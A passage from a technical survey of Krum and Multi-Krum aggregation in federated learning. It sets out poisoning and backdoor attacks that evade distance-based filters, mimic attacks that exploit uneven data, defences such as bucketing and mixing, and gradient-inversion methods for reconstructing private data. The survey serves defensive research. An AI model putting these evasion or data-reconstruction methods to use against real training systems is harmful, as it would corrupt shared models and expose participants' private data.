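On Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes, an error of 90% is no better than guessing. Letting the attacker see the honest updates made little difference, except on the tissue images. Swapping labels had no effect on the first two datasets, so the harm there came from tailoring the malicious update to the selection rule.

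Krum did worse than the rules that treat each parameter separately. Under attacks tailored to those rules, again with partial knowledge, the error on MNIST was 14% for the trimmed mean and 28% for the coordinate-wise median. The honest workers also held different mixes of classes, which made their updates vary more and malicious updates harder to detect.

The tests did not include Multi-Krum. With m = 80, it would have averaged 20 false updates with 60 honest ones, so the false updates together would have moved the output by a quarter of their displacement, as in the example with 25 workers. This shift is much smaller than under Krum, but it doesn't translate directly into an error rate.

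Fang and colleagues also tried to detect the false updates by their effect on the model's loss. For each update, the server computes the aggregate with and without it and compares the two losses on a held-out dataset. This worked in some cases against attacks designed for the trimmed mean, but not against attacks designed for Krum.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, identify a basic flaw in that defence. Suppose the server uses Multi-Krum to compute the two aggregates and the attackers send enormous vectors. Multi-Krum rejects these vectors with or without the update under test, so the two aggregates are almost the same for every worker. Honest and false updates then receive nearly equal scores, and the server may accept some of the enormous vectors.

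### Attacks on an unknown rule

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use a simpler objective, moving the server's output as far as possible from the honest average. They fix a direction and look for the largest displacement at which Krum still selects a false update, or Multi-Krum still selects all of them. Selecting all the false updates also leaves fewer places for honest ones.

They distinguish four kinds of attacker by whether the attacker sees the honest updates and whether it knows the rule for choosing updates. They propose two limits on the false update B for attackers who do not know the rule. In both limits, i and j index the honest updates known to the attacker.

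Min-Max: max ‖B − Vᵢ‖ ≤ max ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖

Min-Sum: Σ ‖B − Vᵢ‖² ≤ the largest such sum for any honest update

The Min-Max attack keeps the false update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The Min-Sum attack limits the sum of the false update's squared distances to the honest updates to the largest such sum for any honest update. Min-Sum is usually stricter, because a single pair of outliers can make the Min-Max limit large.

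With independent noise and many parameters, both limits are about √d · σ, which is also the leeway of a lone attacker. Colluding attackers have more leeway, so identical false updates within either limit would pass Krum's test. Any distance test that keeps honest workers has to accept updates within these limits, so an attacker can defeat Krum without knowing that the server uses it.

In the experiments, 20% of the workers are malicious. The loss in accuracy is the difference between the best model from a training run without the attack and the best model from a run with it. For Krum on MNIST, an attacker who knew the rule and saw the honest updates caused a loss of 33.9 percentage points, compared with 20.5 for the attack by Fang and colleagues. When the attacker could not see the honest updates, the losses were 24.1 and 17.4 points, respectively. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records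 with 100 classes, every kind of attacker reduced Krum's accuracy to about 1%, the same as random guessing.

They report that their attack did about twice as much damage to Multi-Krum as Fang and colleagues' attack did, on both Purchase and FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. But a ratio can make a modest loss look large. On MNIST, the trimmed mean lost 11.0 points of accuracy under the new attack and 1.2 under the old one, and the model was still usable after this ninefold increase.

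Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe the repeated version of Multi-Krum, which runs Krum again after each selection. In their CIFAR-10 setting, with 50 workers and ten attackers, this version can average at most 27 updates, so poisoned updates can make up 37% of the average. The one-pass version with m = 40 would limit them to 25%. The results may therefore overstate the damage to the one-pass version, which most people now call Multi-Krum.

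The effect of the displacement's direction depended on the dataset. On Purchase, pushing Krum's output directly against the honest average reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing. On MNIST, the same direction increased accuracy, and the attack needed a different one to do harm. A negative inner product between Krum's output and the honest average means that the loss rises after one small step, but it does not determine what happens over a whole training run.

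Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own defence, divide-and-conquer, finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards those that lie farthest along it. Honest noise spreads over many directions, while colluders who send the same vector all move in one, and total distance doesn't show this difference. In the example with 25 workers and f = 5, false updates that deviate as far as the distance test allows create about six times as much spread along their shared direction as one honest worker's noise creates along its own.

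The new defence reduced the largest loss from 36.8 percentage points under existing rules to 6.1 on CIFAR-10, and from 11.6 to 1.8 on Purchase. These figures include an attack designed specifically against the defence. Its theoretical guarantee requires all honest workers to draw their data from the same distribution.

### Backdoors that look like ordinary updates

The attacks described so far try to ruin the model. An update that plants a backdoor can be mostly the same as an honest one, with only a small displacement added. Euclidean distance measures the size of that displacement, not its effect on particular inputs.

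Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, tested such an attack with one attacker among ten workers. The attacker wanted the model to classify one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. It could not see the other workers' current updates, but it could work out their previous average from the changes in the shared model. Its update trained the model on ordinary data, taught it the false label, and stayed close to that previous average.

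Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. Random selection would have picked it about four times, so the distance test increased the attacker's influence. The attack succeeded, and the model still performed well on ordinary pictures.

Krum's other weakness here is that it applies the selected update at full weight. Under plain averaging, one worker among ten supplies a tenth of the output, so the attacker had to enlarge the malicious part of its update about tenfold to have the full effect. Against Krum, a factor of two was enough. Multi-Krum with m = 9 would restore most of the dilution, so the attacker would have to enlarge the malicious part, which moves the update away from the honest group, or settle for a small effect that builds up over many rounds. Bhagoji and colleagues did not test Multi-Krum.

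They also tried data poisoning under plain averaging. The backdoor failed even when the attacker added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the picture to its training data, because the other nine workers' updates diluted the attacker's.

Attackers gain a further advantage by targeting rare inputs. In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang and colleagues studied backdoors that affect inputs that rarely occur in the training or test data. Honest workers have few such examples, so their updates do little to correct the model's wrong answers, and measuring accuracy on ordinary test data does not expose the backdoor.

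### Crude backdoors that Krum rejects

Multi-Krum blocks many backdoors. It already suppressed one in the tests by Karakulev and colleagues. *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) included a cruder attack as a baseline, in which the attackers enlarge their poisoned updates. With three malicious workers out of ten in each round, the backdoor worked on 98.5% of marked images under plain averaging, but on 7.9% under Krum and 5.4% under Multi-Krum. Enlarging an update keeps averaging from diluting it, but also makes it an outlier, which a distance test is good at detecting.

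The new attack that the paper introduces succeeded on 100% of marked images under Krum and 99.7% under Multi-Krum.

In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) simulate a group of airlines that jointly train a model to predict how long an engine will last and whether it is close to failure. One operator poisons 30% of its training data so that an unusual temperature reading makes the model report a failing engine as healthy. The table shows how often the backdoor worked, averaged over five runs.

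| Setting | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Coordinate-wise median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four operators | 94.9% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 6.4% |
| Six operators | 45.8% | 18.2% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| Four operators, more varied flight conditions | 99.9% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 16.1% |

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. With four operators and plain averaging, the typical error in an engine's predicted life was 16.9 flight cycles with the backdoor and 16.6 without it. Krum blocked most of the attack but made the predictions less accurate, with an error of 18.7 cycles when there was no attack.

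The operator did not try to make its poisoned update resemble an honest one, which Mitra and colleagues call the most important caveat on their results. They cite another 2026 study, by Foroughi and colleagues, in which a backdoor confined to a few of a network's layers succeeded up to 97% of the time and evaded Multi-Krum. The main experiment also falls outside Krum's guarantee, which requires at least five operators when f = 1, because it had only four. The result is still useful evidence that Krum can stop a careless attacker in a small group.

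Krum is sensitive to the scale of an update, because it compares distances and scaling changes them. Mitra and colleagues wrongly conclude that Krum ignores scale. In their test with four operators, Krum's average error was 23.8 cycles whether the attacker swapped labels, multiplied its update by −2 or multiplied it by −10. They explain this by saying that multiplying an update by a larger number does not change its direction. But in the seven-worker example from earlier, multiplying update A by 10 would raise its score from 0.12 to about 479. The experiment by Xie and colleagues also contradicts the explanation, since short reversed updates defeated Krum and long ones in the same direction did not.

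The small number of workers is a better explanation for the identical results. With n = 4 and f = 1, each update's score depends only on its nearest neighbour, so Krum always selects one of the two updates that are closest together. If the false update is not in that pair, its exact value does not affect the choice.

This also weakens the paper's finding that Krum withstood two attackers among four, both of which scaled their updates by −10. Krum's average error was 24.0 cycles, while plain averaging, the trimmed mean and the median all failed, with errors of 84.0. Krum can only have withstood this attack because the two attackers sent different vectors. If they had sent identical false updates, the distance between them would have been zero, and Krum would have selected one of them in every round.

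### How realistic the attackers are

Many of these experiments give the attacker powers that a real one would probably lack. Fang and colleagues concede that full knowledge has limited applicability and use it as an upper bound on the threat. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr likewise say that their strongest attacker has "limited practical significance". In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar and other colleagues argued that federated learning in production is highly robust to attacks on overall accuracy, even with simple defences that need little computation, because an attacker could realistically control far fewer devices than research papers assume.

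The objection that these attacks assume too much knowledge is fairly weak. On most datasets, the attack by Fang and colleagues did almost as much damage when the attacker could not see honest updates, and the attacker in the sandal experiment did not see them either. Min-Max and Min-Sum show that an attack can also work without knowledge of the aggregation rule.

The objection about numbers is stronger, at least for training on phones. A fifth of a million phones is 200,000 devices. If the server draws 1,000 phones and one is malicious, Multi-Krum with m = 999 dilutes the false update so much that the attacker would have to displace it by 999 times the length of the gradient to reverse a step. This protection comes from averaging, and Krum lacks it because it outputs a single selected update, however many honest phones take part.

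Tests from 2026 relax assumptions about what attackers know more than assumptions about how many there are. The attackers in the study by Subramanian and colleagues do not see honest updates, but they know that the server uses Krum or Multi-Krum, hold data similar to that of honest workers, and supply three of the ten updates in each round. If 1% of a large population were malicious, a random draw of ten would include three or more attackers about once in 8,800 rounds. With 10% malicious, it would happen in about 7% of rounds. The near-perfect success rates therefore apply to small groups or heavily infiltrated ones, and are weak evidence of what attackers could do with a small share of millions of phones.

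An attack's success also depends on what the attacker can change. On most of the datasets that Fang and colleagues used, swapping labels in the training data hurt Krum far less than sending updates designed to exploit its selection rule. The aircraft backdoor, which Krum mostly stopped, also used only poisoned data.

The same number of attackers may also become more effective by coordinating across rounds. According to *PoisonedFL* (2024), existing attacks coordinate false updates within a round but neglect consistency between rounds, which limits their effect when the server uses a defence. Small displacements accumulate when they point the same way in every round, so an experiment in which an attack fails may underestimate the damage that the same number of attackers could do with a more consistent attack.

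Attackers can plausibly make up a large share of a smaller or more open group. Two compromised hospitals in a group of ten are 20% of it. In an open training run, one person can register many machines. A fifth of the nodes in Pluralis-8B, the run on strangers' computers, would be 66 machines. In a run of that kind, whether an attacker can reach the 20% that these papers assume depends mainly on how much they are willing to pay.

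## What happens when honest participants hold different data

Multi-Krum's guarantees depend on how far apart honest updates are. In the examples so far, that distance came from sampling noise. It also grows when the data is heterogeneous, meaning that its distribution differs between honest workers. Researchers often call such data "non-IID", for "not independent and identically distributed". For example, hospitals that specialise in different diseases would send different updates even if each used all its records in every round.

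### Why honest updates move apart

Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, explain the effect for workers that hold different proportions of each class. A worker's gradient is roughly a weighted average of one gradient per class:

gradient of worker i ≈ Σ p(i, c) · μ(c), summed over the classes c

where p(i, c) is the share of class c in the worker's data and μ(c) is the average gradient over all examples of that class. When they trained a small network to tell three species of iris apart, the class gradients were often more than 90° apart, and two were at times nearly opposite.

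Suppose there are only two classes, and one worker has 90% of its data in the first class while another has 10%. Their gradients then differ by 0.8 times the difference between the two class gradients. Neither larger batches nor momentum reduces this difference. In the earlier example with a gradient of length 0.1, momentum with β = 0.99 cut the sampling noise from 1 to 0.07. If the workers' true gradients also differed from their average by 0.5, momentum would not reduce that 0.5, and attackers could shift their updates by a similar amount without standing out from the honest workers.

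Researchers usually simulate heterogeneous data by dividing a standard dataset unevenly. Many draw the proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to 1. A smaller value of its parameter α makes the shares more uneven. With ten equally common classes and α = 0.1, about 77% of workers would have more than half of their data in a single class. That falls to 34% at α = 0.3, 2% at α = 1 and almost none at α = 3. These figures assume that each worker's mix of classes is a separate draw. Some experiments instead use a draw to divide each class among the workers, so the same α can produce slightly different splits in different papers.

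Uneven data makes federated training harder even without attackers. *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that accuracy fell on every dataset and training became less stable as α shrank. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026), a method designed for uneven data beat federated averaging by 19 and 29 percentage points on two traffic-sign datasets at α = 0.1. A fair test of Multi-Krum on such data therefore needs a comparison with federated averaging when nobody attacks.

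### A minority that looks like an attack

Suppose ten honest workers train a model with one parameter. Their data differs, so seven send 0 and three send 1. The operator has set f = 2 and m = 8 as a precaution, so each score covers six neighbours.

- A worker that sends 0 has six others at the same value and scores 0.
- A worker that sends 1 has two others at the same value and four neighbours at distance 1, so it scores 4.

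Multi-Krum keeps the seven zeros and a single 1, so it outputs 0.125, while the true average is 0.3. Krum would output 0. If the operator allowed for one attacker instead of two, with m = 9, Multi-Krum would keep two of the ones and output 0.22.

Workers with rare data lose their influence. A hospital that treats an unusual disease looks much like an attacker to the server, because few other updates resemble its own. Exclusions caused by sampling noise roughly even out over time, since the noise affects a different worker in each round, but a worker with unusual data is far from the others in every round. If the server breaks ties by choosing the smallest identifier, as Blanchard and colleagues do, two of the three workers in the example never contribute.

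Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) showed in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* how much differences in honest workers' data can matter even without an attacker. They removed examples from MNIST so that each digit had about half as many as the one before, and the most common digit had 500 times as many as the rarest. They then sorted the examples by digit and split them into equal parts. With 24 workers (the number in the paper's appendix; the main text gives 20), about 12 would hold only the most common digit, and three would hold all the examples of the seven rarest digits.

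| Rule | Accuracy, data shuffled | Accuracy, data sorted by digit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

An accuracy of 90% is worse than it sounds because the test set was thinned out in the same way. The three most common digits made up about 87% of it, so a model could score nearly 90% without recognising most of the other digits. Centred clipping did as well as averaging. It pulls distant updates closer to a reference point and then averages them all, so it never excludes a worker completely.

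The experiment did not include Multi-Krum. With f = 0 and m = 24, Multi-Krum is the plain average and would not have failed. With f = 3 and m = 21, it would leave out three updates. Those from the three workers with the seven rarest digits would be the most likely to be excluded, because they have the fewest similar neighbours.

### Attackers who copy honest workers

Attackers can make the exclusion worse without sending anything unusual. Suppose that six of the ten workers are honest and send 0, two are honest and send 1, and two are Byzantine and send 0. Each worker that sends 1 has one of its six nearest neighbours at the same value and five at distance 1, so its score is 5. The workers that send 0 all score 0, so Multi-Krum selects their eight updates, which fill every place. It outputs 0, while the honest average is 0.25.

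When Multi-Krum selects m = n − f updates, f attackers who copy the majority can exclude a minority of up to f honest workers. The server cannot filter out the attackers by inspecting their updates, because each is identical to an honest one.

Karimireddy and colleagues call this kind of attack "mimic". In their version, all the attackers copy one honest worker. To choose that worker, they watch the updates for about one pass through the data, find the direction in which honest updates vary most, and pick a worker whose updates lie far along it. The test used 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and the full MNIST dataset sorted by digit. Krum reached 37% accuracy and plain averaging reached 93%. When every worker had the same mix of digits, Krum reached 90% under the same attack.

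With 20 honest workers and ten digits, each honest worker has only about one other with the same digit, while the copied worker's update has five exact copies. Krum therefore tends to keep selecting the copied update, and the model learns mostly from one worker's data. Multi-Krum with m = 20 would average the six identical updates with 14 others. The copied worker's data would get 30% of the weight instead of 5%, and the data of five honest workers would get none. These weights are calculated from the selection rule because Karimireddy and colleagues did not test Multi-Krum here either.

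Uneven data can also make an attacker look more typical than the honest workers. In another test, two of 20 workers trained on false labels, and Krum selected one of them almost every time. This is probably because the attackers had access to the whole dataset, so their updates averaged over all ten digits and lay near the middle, while each honest worker's update reflected only one or two digits.

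### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a repair called bucketing, which the server applies before the aggregation rule:

1. It shuffles the updates into a random order.
2. It divides them into groups, or buckets, of s updates each.
3. It averages the updates in each bucket.
4. It runs Krum, Multi-Krum or another rule on these averages.

Each bucket averages updates from workers with different data, so the buckets resemble one another more than the original updates do. The expected squared distance between two honest buckets falls by a factor of s. But one false update is enough to spoil a bucket, so the share of false inputs can rise by the same factor.

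Grouping updates into buckets lowers the number of attackers the rule can tolerate. With 100 workers, the condition 2f + 2 < n allows f = 48 attackers. Buckets of two leave 50 inputs and allow 23 attackers, and buckets of four leave 25 inputs and allow 11.

In the example with seven zeros and three ones, grouping the updates into pairs gives five buckets, so the operator can allow for only one attacker. Multi-Krum then scores each bucket against two neighbours and keeps four. Two-thirds of the time, the three ones land in different pairs, so the buckets are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the output is 0.375. Otherwise, two of the ones share a pair, so the buckets are 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the output is 0.125. Over many rounds the output averages 0.29, which is close to the true 0.3 and better than the 0.22 that Multi-Krum gives with f = 1 and no bucketing.

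Bucketing reduces the differences between inputs on average, but an unlucky shuffle can leave them large in a particular round, a weakness that Allouah and colleagues criticise. In a third of rounds in this example, the output is further from the truth than it would be without bucketing.

With buckets of two, Krum's accuracy rose from 89.9% to 93.3% in the experiment without attackers. Under the mimic attack it rose from 37% to 53%, still far below plain averaging. Part of the shortfall may be because the guarantee for Krum with bucketing requires fewer than a quarter of the buckets to be corrupted. Five attackers among 25 workers can exceed that limit by corrupting five of the 13 buckets. The geometric median's guarantee allows up to half of the buckets to be corrupted, and its accuracy under the same attack rose from 79% to 91%.

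### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues use groups of similar updates instead of random groups. For each update, the server finds the n − f nearest updates, including the update itself, and replaces it with their average. It then applies the aggregation rule to the n averages. Because the method doesn't shuffle the updates, the same updates always give the same result.

At most f of the updates in any average are false, so at least n − 2f are honest. With 17 workers and f = 4, each average contains 13 updates, at least nine of them honest, so even an extreme false update is mixed with a majority of honest ones. Unlike bucketing, the method does not increase the number of false inputs, and it works for any f below n/2 if the aggregation rule applied afterwards also does. It takes on the order of n²d operations, as Krum does.

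Mixing brings the minority closer to the majority, but it doesn't restore the minority's full weight. In the example with seven 0s and three 1s, f = 2, so each average contains eight updates. Each 0 becomes 0.125, the average of seven 0s and one 1. Each 1 becomes 0.375, the average of three 1s and five 0s. The gap between the groups shrinks from 1 to 0.25, and the variance falls by a factor of 16. But the mean of all ten inputs also falls, from 0.3 to 0.2, because the majority's values enter more of the averages. Multi-Krum with m = 8 then outputs 0.156, only slightly closer to the original mean than the 0.125 it outputs without mixing.

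Krum gains more from mixing than Multi-Krum does, since its output rises from 0 to 0.125. After mixing, the single vector Krum selects is an average of n − f updates, which is close to what Multi-Krum computes without mixing.

The theory points the same way. If a rule has a robustness coefficient of at most κ, mixing gives it one of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

This coefficient shrinks in proportion to the share of attackers, whereas the coefficient of Krum alone stays above a fixed value. With 100 workers and one attacker, the bound for Krum falls from about 5.9 to 0.56. With ten attackers it rises slightly, from 6.6 to 6.7, so the bound improves only when attackers are few. Multi-Krum with m = n − f gains less in theory because, by the earlier calculation that separated it from Krum, its error already shrinks with the share of attackers.

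Mixing can help in practice even where the theory guarantees little. Allouah and colleagues tested it with Krum on MNIST, using 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and very uneven data (α = 0.1). The table shows the best accuracy reached during training. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98%.

| Attack | Krum | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small displacements | 10% | 45% | 78% |
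| Reversed average of honest updates | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| False labels | 13% | 56% | 93% |
| Reversed gradients | 51% | 48% | 82% |
| Copies of an honest worker | 87% | 95% | 98% |

### Recent measurements with Multi-Krum

Erbani and colleagues ran a similar set of attacks against Multi-Krum itself. They also used 17 workers and MNIST, but the workers' data differed much less (α = 3). Each result is the accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks, averaged over the whole of training, so it is lower than the final accuracy.

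| Byzantine workers among 17 | Multi-Krum | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.5% | 92.4% | 93.6% |
| 4 | 92.3% | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| 6 | 30.6% | 30.6% | 90.6% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 8.0% |

Multi-Krum worked without mixing against up to four attackers. Against six, it produced a usable model only with mixing. The last row exceeds the original rule's limit of seven attackers for 17 workers. The worst attack in that row used false labels, and accuracy fell well below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model had learned those labels.

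Bucketing made Multi-Krum slightly worse with two or four attackers. With four attackers, grouping the updates in pairs leaves nine buckets, and the attackers can corrupt four of them. With six or eight attackers, the recommended bucket size is one, so bucketing changes nothing.

For more uneven data, Erbani and colleagues average the results over four rules: Multi-Krum, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. The next table again shows results under the most damaging attack. Its last column is for their own method, which changes how workers train.

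| Dataset and attackers | α | Rule alone | With bucketing | With mixing | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 of 17 | 3 | 92% | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| MNIST, 4 of 17 | 0.3 | 71% | 85% | 86% | 92% |
| MNIST, 6 of 17 | 0.3 | 30% | 30% | 50% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 of 17 | 3 | 50% | 56% | 53% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 of 17 | 0.3 | 18% | 18% | 18% | 47% |

On CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, neither bucketing nor mixing helped against the worst attack. The good results on handwritten digits may therefore be weak evidence of how well these methods work on harder tasks.

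The new method corrects for differences in the workers' class mixes when each worker computes its loss. The workers agree on a target mix of classes. Each worker then multiplies the loss on every example by the target share of the example's class divided by that class's share in the worker's own data. If the target is a third for each of three classes and a worker's shares are 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6, examples of the two rare classes count double and the rest count half. This replaces the local shares p(i, c) with the target shares in the formula for a worker's gradient, so honest updates become similar.

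Reweighting works only for classes that the worker has. No weight can make up for missing examples, so workers that each hold a single digit would still send updates in different directions. The method also needs a target mix of classes. If the server calculates it from the workers' class shares, the workers have to reveal those shares, and attackers can lie about theirs. Erbani and colleagues tested such lies and found that training was usually still more accurate than without reweighting, though the advantage sometimes disappeared when nearly half of the workers were Byzantine.

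*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) compared Multi-Krum with the trimmed mean when 15% of the workers were compromised and all workers added random noise to protect their data. Multi-Krum defended better when the workers had similar data, but the trimmed mean did better when the data was very uneven.

The type of attack also matters. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025) tested Krum, Multi-Krum and two other variants on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets. All four were more accurate than plain averaging when attackers injected noise, even on uneven data. They all failed when attackers swapped labels, and uneven data made the results worse.

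### The limit that no rule escapes

The repairs are still subject to a lower bound that applies to every rule. Bareilles and colleagues state that the worst-case squared error is at least f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance. The bound exists because a server cannot distinguish an unusual honest worker from a hostile one. In the example with two attackers, the two ones are honest, but the server would receive the same eight zeros and two ones if the ones were false.

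A robust rule therefore outputs 0 in both cases. When the ones are honest, its squared error is a third of the honest variance, which is exactly the bound for n = 10 and f = 2. Multi-Krum does as well on these ten updates as any robust rule can, even though it ignores two honest workers completely. (It does worse on others, such as the three clusters described earlier.)

For 17 workers, the limit is 0.15 with two attackers, 0.44 with four, 1.2 with six and 8 with eight. Once it exceeds 1, the error can be larger than the typical distance between an honest update and the honest average. Multi-Krum's accuracy in the tests by Erbani and colleagues also collapsed between four and six attackers. The limit applies to the worst set of updates, however, and the mixing results show that better accuracy than Multi-Krum's was possible against the particular attacks tested.

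More training doesn't help. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, for any training method, there are honest workers whose data leaves the squared gradient at the end at least of order

δ · ζ²

where δ is the share of Byzantine workers and ζ² is the allowed variance between the honest workers' true gradients. They describe the server's difficulty in plain terms: a strange update may be an attack, or it may come from an honest worker with valuable and unusual data.

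They also prove that the error can go to zero despite the attackers if the model has enough parameters to fit every honest worker's data at once. As such a model improves, all the honest gradients shrink towards zero, so their differences shrink too and malicious updates become harder to disguise as honest ones. Their measurements on MNIST support this idea, because the differences between honest gradients, relative to the average gradient, were smaller in larger networks.

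However, the theorem requires the differences to stay small throughout training. The ratio of the honest gradients' typical deviation to the length of their average must be below 1/√(60cδ), where c measures the quality of the aggregation rule and δ is the fraction of Byzantine workers. With 20% Byzantine workers and c = 1, the limit is 0.29. If ten equal groups of workers each held images of a different digit, and their gradients were equally long and at right angles, the ratio would be 3.

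## Why Multi-Krum does not protect privacy

Multi-Krum protects the shared model from hostile workers, but it relies on a trusted server. Privacy means protecting the workers from each other and from the server, which may follow the protocol and still analyze everything it receives. A server that runs Multi-Krum in the ordinary way receives every worker's update in full each round, including the updates it then rejects.

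Papers on robust rules sometimes confuse robustness with privacy. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* claims in its abstract that a new variant of Krum improves "privacy guarantees". But the server computes the distances on unprotected updates, so the workers get no more privacy than in any other federated system. The experiments measure only accuracy under attack. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) more accurately notes that Multi-Krum and similar rules assume access to raw or lightly processed updates, which leaves them open to attacks that infer private information.

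### Secure aggregation hides the distances

The usual protection in federated learning is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) explains that each pair of workers agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose three workers hold the updates 5, 7 and 9. The first and second share the number 40, the first and third share 13, and the second and third share 25. The first worker sends 5 + 40 + 13 = 58, the second sends 7 − 40 + 25 = −8, and the third sends 9 − 13 − 25 = −29. The server cannot learn anything about an update from its masked number alone, but the three masked numbers add up to 21, the true sum. A real protocol uses a separate random number for every parameter and does the arithmetic modulo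 a large prime, so each masked value is uniformly random. If a worker drops out, the remaining workers help the server remove that worker's masks.

Multi-Krum cannot select updates from their sum alone. In an example with five workers, one parameter, f = 1 and m = 4, each score covers two neighbours.

| Updates of workers 1 to 5 | Sum | Worker left out | Multi-Krum's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
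| −2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

Under secure aggregation the server gets 10 in both cases, so it can't determine which worker to leave out or whether to output 0 or 3. Distances between the masked updates don't help, because they depend on the masks.

Multi-Krum needs only the distances between pairs of updates to compute its scores, though, and most private versions rely on this.

### What successive models reveal

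Even perfectly private scoring would not hide the result. Every worker receives the model before and after a round, and anyone who knows the learning rate γ can work out the server's output:

F = (x − x(new)) / γ

With Krum, F is one worker's complete update, so every worker, Byzantine or not, receives a peer's update in each round. The other workers may not know whose it is, but the server does. In the Flower implementation, where workers send whole models and m is 1 by default, the new shared model is the selected worker's model, so no subtraction is needed to recover it.

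With a larger m, the workers see only an average of m updates. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) treats the other workers' contributions as a mask for each worker's update, and measures how much information about a single worker the aggregate still reveals. Averaging usually helps, but it does not guarantee privacy. In many language models, for example, each word has its own row of parameters, and a worker whose text does not contain the word contributes zeros to that row. If only one of 20 selected workers has used a rare surname, multiplying that row of the average by 20 recovers the worker's values exactly.

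Colluding workers can also subtract their own updates from the total. If five of the 20 selected updates are theirs, they learn the sum of the other 15.

The list of selected workers can also reveal private information. Multi-Krum tends to exclude the same unusual workers in every round, so if the workers are hospitals, anyone who sees the list can learn that a particular hospital's patients differ from those at the other hospitals.

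### Reconstructing data from an update

Gradient inversion is an attack that reconstructs training examples from an update. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe the principle. The attacker starts with a guess at the data, which can be random noise, and computes the gradient that the guess would produce. It then adjusts the guess step by step to bring that gradient closer to the observed update V:

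minimise D(∇L(x, y), V) over x and y

where x is the guessed input, y its guessed label, L the model's loss and D a measure of difference. This is possible because the attacker has the model's parameters.

Zhu and colleagues introduced the attack in 2019 and demonstrated it on small, simple networks. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues compared the directions of the gradients and favoured guesses in which neighbouring pixels are similar. They recovered larger images from ResNet, a much deeper type of network.

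For some networks, the attacker can calculate the data directly from the gradients. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) studies networks whose first layer connects every input to every neuron, and whose neurons output zero unless their total input is positive. If only one example x in a batch activates a neuron, the gradient for the neuron's weights is c·x and the gradient for its bias is c, for some number c. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives x. For example, if x = (0.2, 0.7) and c = −0.5, the worker sends (−0.1, −0.35) and −0.5, and the division returns (0.2, 0.7).

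In a large batch, most neurons respond to several examples. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi therefore subtract each recovered example's contribution from the gradient. This can leave another neuron with only one example, which they then recover and subtract too. They report that a server that only observes one round can recover 94% to 100% of ImageNet photographs in batches of up to 128. The best earlier passive attack handled batches of about 65 with a first layer of the same width.

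This also affects what Multi-Krum's output reveals, because the average of gradients from equal-sized batches is the gradient of the combined batch. If Multi-Krum averages the gradients of eight workers with 16 examples each, the other workers see the gradient of a batch of 128, which is within the new attack's range for this type of network.

Valadi and colleagues, however, found that reconstruction by gradual adjustment is improbable for modern image models, even when the attacker has the correct labels and workers use a batch of one, which *CENSOR* (2025) calls the easiest setting to attack. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when workers trained in the normal way. One of them, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable when workers left its normalisation layers in the mode meant for using a finished model.

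The two results are compatible because they concern different models and methods. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's method requires a fully connected first layer, which most modern image models lack. It also requires the gradient of a single batch, whereas federated workers often take many local steps before sending anything. The paper by Valadi and colleagues leaves out attacks that calculate the data directly, attackers with a generative model trained on similar data, and servers that tamper with the model. Five of that paper's seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, so independent confirmation would be useful.

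Their conclusion also covers only images. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), attacks now extend to language models, where gradients may expose sensitive text, and to information that accumulates over several rounds. The passive attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered a complete batch of 64 records from tabular data.

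This risk affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers trained a model on tabular data to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project ended without an extension.

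Some of the measures that make Multi-Krum more robust also bear on privacy. Larger batches generally make inversion harder. Momentum does not hide anything from a server that sees every update, because the server can undo the averaging:

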